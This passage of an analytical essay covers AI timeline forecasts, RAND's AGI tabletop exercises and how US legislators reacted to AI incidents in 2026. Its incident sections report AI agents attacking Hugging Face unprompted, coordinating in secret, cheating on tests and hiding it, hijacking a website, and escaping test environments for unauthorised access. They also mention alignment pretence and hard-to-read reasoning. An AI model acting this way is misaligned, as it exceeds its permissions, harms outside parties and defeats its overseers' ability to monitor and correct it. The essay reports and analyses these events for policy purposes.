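The date for the superhuman coder came largely from a model that extended METR's time horizons. The main criticism concerns the shape of the curve. Growth is exponential if each doubling takes as long as the last, and "superexponential" if each takes less time. Switching from one to the other can change the forecast enormously.

The table compares the two curves, assuming that the horizon is one hour today and the next doubling takes four months. It includes two possible thresholds because nobody knows what horizon would make a model a superhuman coder.

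| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 44 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 70 months | 34 months |

On the second curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even an absurdly high threshold gives an early date. The date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and a few years of data aren't enough to show which shape is right. The AI Futures Project now describes the uncertain threshold and the disputed curve as "huge weaknesses" of its time-horizon method.

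Its preferred replacement starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If U is the present speed-up, T is the speed-up at which a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI, and U − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, to reach the target. He considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for the present speed-up. With that value, reaching the target takes 44 months, so uncertainty about the present speed-up can change the estimate by almost two years. Part of the evidence for a present speed-up of 2 comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

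Time horizons, programming speed-ups and company revenue all give similar dates in the updated model, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to stress-test influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as scientists test climate models.

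The forecasters also disagreed among themselves. The original model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Eli Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for errors that nobody had found yet. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo's team expected.

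In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, he guessed that companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. This milestone is much less demanding than the AGI that the LEAP experts expect around 2050.

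Comparing his dates can also mislead, because since mid-2026 the team's published forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Officials can't treat such dates as plain predictions, particularly if they are considering a slowdown.

### From prediction to plan

Other scenarios have followed, including *Europe 2031* and *AI 2040*. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think governments should do. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the United States and China delays it until 2040.

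The central proposal is a slowdown that each country can verify. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year it might take on the present course. Several companies in several countries would continue development, but more slowly. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would still roughly double every year, which would be faster than any growth in economic history.

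*AI 2027* fails as a prediction if events turn out differently, but *AI 2040* offers advice that could be good even if no government follows it. *AI 2040* is better judged by whether inspectors could detect cheating and whether either country would sign.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants make the decisions in a scenario themselves. RAND runs a series called Infinite Potential, in which players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present options, and the players recommend what the president should do.

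Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Their combined playing time was more than 1,400 hours, which works out at about 13 people per session. RAND has since run hundreds of such simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

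Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six sessions that used the same scenario. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold it says represents AGI and wants direct government support.

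Both pieces of news depend on technical claims that the players had to judge. Spies might confirm that Beijing has approved the money, but that wouldn't show whether $200 billion can buy AGI in a year. The American company has a motive to exaggerate, since it is asking for help. Even with far more time, real evaluators find such claims hard to judge. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic produced only a rough estimate.

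Players' recommendations depended so heavily on what they thought AGI was that two players could hear the same briefing and recommend nearly opposite policies. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it made a crisis with China more likely. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind favoured an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead.

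Players agreed more on what the government lacked. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to better understand frontier AI, both at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with AI companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

### What an exercise can show

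Exercises are good at revealing missing plans. If a dozen experienced people can't say who would test a company's claim to have built AGI, the government probably has no settled answer. The aggressive responses in Two Moonshots would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Officials can work out now who has the authority to do that, and within what limits, without knowing whether such a crisis will happen.

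A gap is more convincing if it appears in several scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people, including senior officials, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. If those players also struggled to verify what a model could do, the difficulty would probably not be due only to the plot of Two Moonshots.

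Running more sessions can't show how likely the plot is. RAND tells the players that China has launched its programme, and they can't object that this is unlikely, so their alarm isn't evidence that it would happen. Players also hear about the Chinese programme before they hear from the American company, which could make them see the company's request as part of a race. RAND could test this by reversing the order in half of the sessions.

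Sarma and colleagues argue that planners don't need to agree on a probability before they prepare. Defence officials plan for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is, and plans for a severe crisis often help in milder ones. The argument is partly right, but officials have time to rehearse only a few crises, and they need at least a rough idea of the odds to choose which.

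### Vivid stories and probabilities

Detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations the following year, and another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

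The general danger in *AI 2027* could be more likely than 11%, because many other sequences of events could lead to it, with a different thief or no theft at all. Finding one step implausible therefore doesn't necessarily refute the scenario's conclusion.

The title of *AI 2027* added to the confusion. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to a footnote in the scenario. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, a 15% chance in 2027, and a smaller chance in each later year. That makes 2027 the most likely year, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it.

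Journalists often dropped this distinction. When the team published later dates, the Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, treated one ending of the story as a predicted event that Kokotajlo had moved to a later date. The article noted that the new forecast contained no date for humanity's destruction. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

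Vivid scenarios are also useful because people may read a dozen charts without thinking about what they imply. One reader wrote in *Checking in on AI-2027* that the scenario was the first thing to convey "viscerally" how urgent and dangerous AI progress might be. Six months later, the reader compared its predictions with events, which is a sensible thing to do with a story that has made a strong impression.

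Researchers would have to measure decision-makers' beliefs before and after a scenario to find out how it changes them. The published takeaways from Two Moonshots cover what players argued and recommended, so readers can't tell whether players already held those views when they arrived. RAND could ask players beforehand how likely they think AGI is within five years, and which agency they would call first if a company claimed to have built it. It could repeat the questions at the end of the session and three months later, and also ask them of a second group that had only read a factual briefing.

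A good exercise should improve what players know about agencies and plans, but it gives them no new evidence about when AGI will arrive. If their estimates of that date shifted much more than the second group's, the most likely explanation would be that the story was vivid. Some players might have a better reason, such as noticing for the first time how one step could lead to the next, so RAND could ask players to explain any large change.

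## Events that changed attention

Three events in 2026 drew a lot of attention to advanced AI and gave legislators something to respond to: Anthropic's decision in the spring to restrict a model, an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, and a researcher's resignation in September.

Some people who worry about AI have long hoped for a "warning shot", a small disaster that would persuade everyone before a large one happened. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticised this hope in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). Elmore thinks an event changes someone's mind only if it confirms something the person already thought would be telling, the person recognises this quickly, and it points to an obvious action. Elmore had spent years working out what one AI ability would imply about others and how long regulation would take, and compares these ideas to a row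 of dominoes, the first of which ChatGPT knocked over. People who hadn't already worked through such ideas just saw a clever chatbot.

An example with probabilities shows why the first condition matters. Suppose two legislators each think there is a 20% chance that companies will lose control of AI within a few years, and then AI agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack. One legislator thinks such an attack is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, so this legislator's estimate rises to 50%. The other considers the attack an ordinary software fault, equally likely either way, and stays at 20%.

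### Mythos in the spring

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic then met officials at the White House, and an executive order followed, though it nearly fell through. In May, 35 members of Congress, about one in 15, signed a letter about the model. In early August the Trump administration began offering voluntary security checks of advanced models before release, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The White House shared an outline with a few technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and one group sued, according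 to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

The head of CeSIA believes that Mythos and the White House meeting may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risk than all civil-society groups combined. But in meetings with ministers' staff, CeSIA's head found that they thought only about hacking, and many asked whether even that was hype. CeSIA's head had to keep explaining that Anthropic was good at marketing but the underlying trend was real. The G7's latest ministerial declaration at the time covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

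Mythos met all three of Elmore's conditions fairly well for cyber risk. Security officials already knew that automated hacking would be dangerous, Anthropic's restriction was easy to notice, and the obvious action was to fix vulnerable software. It didn't meet even the first condition for loss of control. Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because people might misuse it, and an official could accept that without concluding that the model might disobey people.

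The officials' narrow lesson was partly reasonable, but they seem to have missed the evidence about pace. If the cost of a given ability falls about 13-fold a year, an ability that only selected organisations had in spring 2026 could be cheap and widespread by the next spring. This account comes only from CeSIA's head, who mostly describes France and international bodies, so officials in Washington may have drawn other conclusions.

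### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had also cheated on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

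Unlike Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face was direct evidence about control, because nobody had asked the agents to carry it out. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without saying so (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A legislator who followed these events could learn that such incidents had happened several times and that companies might not report them promptly.

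Few legislators were following it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each called for hearings, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule them. One congressional staffer told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". By early September Irwin could find no committee preparing a hearing. The Senate was away until 14 September, and House leaders had just cancelled two weeks of meetings so that members could campaign. Members also had a budget bill and the war with Iran to deal with.

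People with different expectations reacted very differently to the incident. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped METR investigate it, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". The incident was also hard to recognise quickly as something new. Company data breaches are common, and investigators took weeks to piece together the unusual part, which was how the agents had cooperated and concealed their work. A hearing was an obvious next step, but hardly anyone was in Washington to hold one.

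Agreeing in advance on what evidence would be alarming doesn't guarantee agreement when it appears. CeSIA's head recalls that AI safety researchers had broadly agreed that catching a model pretending to share its developers' goals would be an "absolute shut-it-down moment". When Anthropic published evidence of something like this, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted.

### Coxon's resignation

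Jacob Coxon had worked on AI for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned, gave up his shares in Anthropic, and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

Coxon's post gave legislators information about what people inside the companies believed, but it reported no new measurement or incident. His colleagues' replies made those beliefs much harder to dismiss as one man's opinion. They also made it close to common knowledge among those involved that current staff held these beliefs and were willing to state them under their own names.

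Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

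Members backed a wide range of proposals, which required them to accept very different things.

| Proposal | Prominent backers | What a supporter has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A select committee on AI | Gallego, Lieu, Foster | Congress needs to understand AI better |
| A shutdown mechanism ("kill switch") for AI systems | Lieu, Moran | Developers may not keep one unless the law requires it |
| Federal tests for loss of control and other dangers | Hawley, Blumenthal | Companies' own tests aren't enough |
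| A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Sanders, Casar | The danger outweighs the benefits and the risk of falling behind |

Sanders and Casar formally unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Congressional leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

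Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a safety bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the effort, and that the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the election. OpenAI supported the talks. Gold and Wu reported that Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the resulting bill would let the industry police itself. Congress left for the campaign without passing a law.

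Doubts about motives crossed party lines. David Sacks had already called the companies' position a possible attempt to capture their regulators. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, later complained more broadly that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it", he wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The senior Democrat on one House committee simply thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

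Coxon's warning met Elmore's second condition far better than the Hugging Face incident did, because anyone can understand an insider giving up money to say that a product might kill everyone. It met the first condition only for people who already considered insiders' fears good evidence. It met the third least well, because it suggested that Congress should do something, and members already had at least four ideas about what to do.

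### The hearing of 30 September

A Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the hearing that Casar and others had wanted in August. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, invited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

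Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't fully understand.

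To slow the automation of AI research, Kokotajlo proposed that companies use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research and development, such as 10%. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half. Tadepalli's formula for research at Anthropic, which raises compute to the power of 0.45, can be used to roughly estimate the effect. Cutting research compute to a fifth while labour stays the same would reduce the pace to about 48% of its current level (0.2^0.45). The real slowdown would probably be larger, since AI agents that also need chips do some of that labour. It would also be temporary, because if a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, a 10% share will equal today's research compute after about 14 months.

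Hawley said of companies whose agents cause damage, "If you break it, you pay for it", and announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the law on negligence and defective products might already cover some cases, but he wanted Congress to make developers liable for the most serious harm even if they hadn't been careless. Criminal law is harder to apply, because hacking offences usually require proof of what a person intended.

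The evidence about Hugging Face didn't bring the senators much closer to agreement. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, stressed the need to compete with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", Ernst said. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about losing ground if China didn't accept similar limits. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about fraud and harm to children.

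Some of the testimony also supported the narrower lesson about cyber risk. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily inventing new kinds. He described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A senator could conclude from this that utilities need better security without forming a view on whether AI would soon do its own research.

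### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control on 3 January 2027. On 19 November, 26 House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of the founders were Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes as notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The founders cited the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure as reasons for Congress to understand the risks better. The attack had seemed forgotten in August, but legislators still found it useful four months after it happened.

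The same day, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for Senate majority leader. He asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also proposed a select committee to help the Senate keep up. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint House-Senate committee, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy.

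The pace of AI progress also competed for attention with other subjects, including other AI issues. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue. Its newest entry in late November concerned Nvidia and its chief executive. Other headings cover data centres, government surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. In early December, Newsweek reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still waiting in committee.

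### Why attention did not become agreement

Suppose 75 of the 100 senators want Congress to act on AI, but 25 will accept only a ban on superintelligence, 25 only compulsory testing, and 25 only liability for damage. No bill can get more than 25 votes. If the senators who favour a ban would settle for testing, the testing bill would get 50.

Even 50 votes would not be enough, because most Senate bills need 60 to end debate. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all are present. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described how Democrats were divided between compromise and sweeping rules before the September warnings.

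This helps explain why so many members proposed a committee. The House can create one by a simple majority, and members can support it without agreeing on the danger. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also supported a select committee, because it would save other members' staff from learning so much about AI. Support for a committee is therefore weak evidence that members share a view of AI progress. Some other Democrats objected because a new panel might take work from their own committees.

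Attention can also make people more certain of what they already thought. Someone who feared losing a race with China could take the Hugging Face attack as proof of how powerful American AI had become, and so as a reason to go faster, while someone who feared loss of control could cite it as a reason to stop.

### What the three episodes can't prove about cause

Semafor's report on the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks is the most direct evidence that an event changed what politicians did. Its sources are unnamed people involved in the negotiations, who were in a good position to know but also had a reason to present their bill as an answer to public alarm.

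Other proposals came before Coxon's resignation. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban by 4 September, four days before the resignation, so it can't have caused the ban proposal. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill well before then, although they used the alarm to press for a vote (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). These members had mostly decided what to propose already, and the event brought their proposals more attention.

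The events also came too close together to separate their effects. Reuters revealed the German incident on 4 September, and Coxon resigned on the 8th. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on the 9th to ask for safety legislation. Amodei published his essay on the 12th, and the Senate returned on the 14th. A member who spoke out on the 15th could have been reacting to any of these, or to voters at home. More members would probably have talked about AI that week even without the resignation, because they were back in Washington and reporters could ask them.

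News reports also focus on people who react. Even if "dozens" of members calling for action meant as many as 60, another 475 did not, and the reports don't show how many of those had heard the warnings and rejected them. Several of the most active members were interested long before 2026. Ted Lieu had voiced alarm in 2023, and Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, two of the new caucus's three leaders, had also shown an earlier interest in advanced AI. This fits Elmore's claim that events move people who are already prepared, but it also fits the possibility that reporters call the members they know will have something to say.

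Elmore's conditions are hard to test after the event, because an observer can explain whatever a legislator did by saying that the conditions were or were not met. A fair test needs a record made beforehand. Researchers could ask legislators now which events would change their minds about AI and what they would do in response, then compare those answers with what they do after the next incident.
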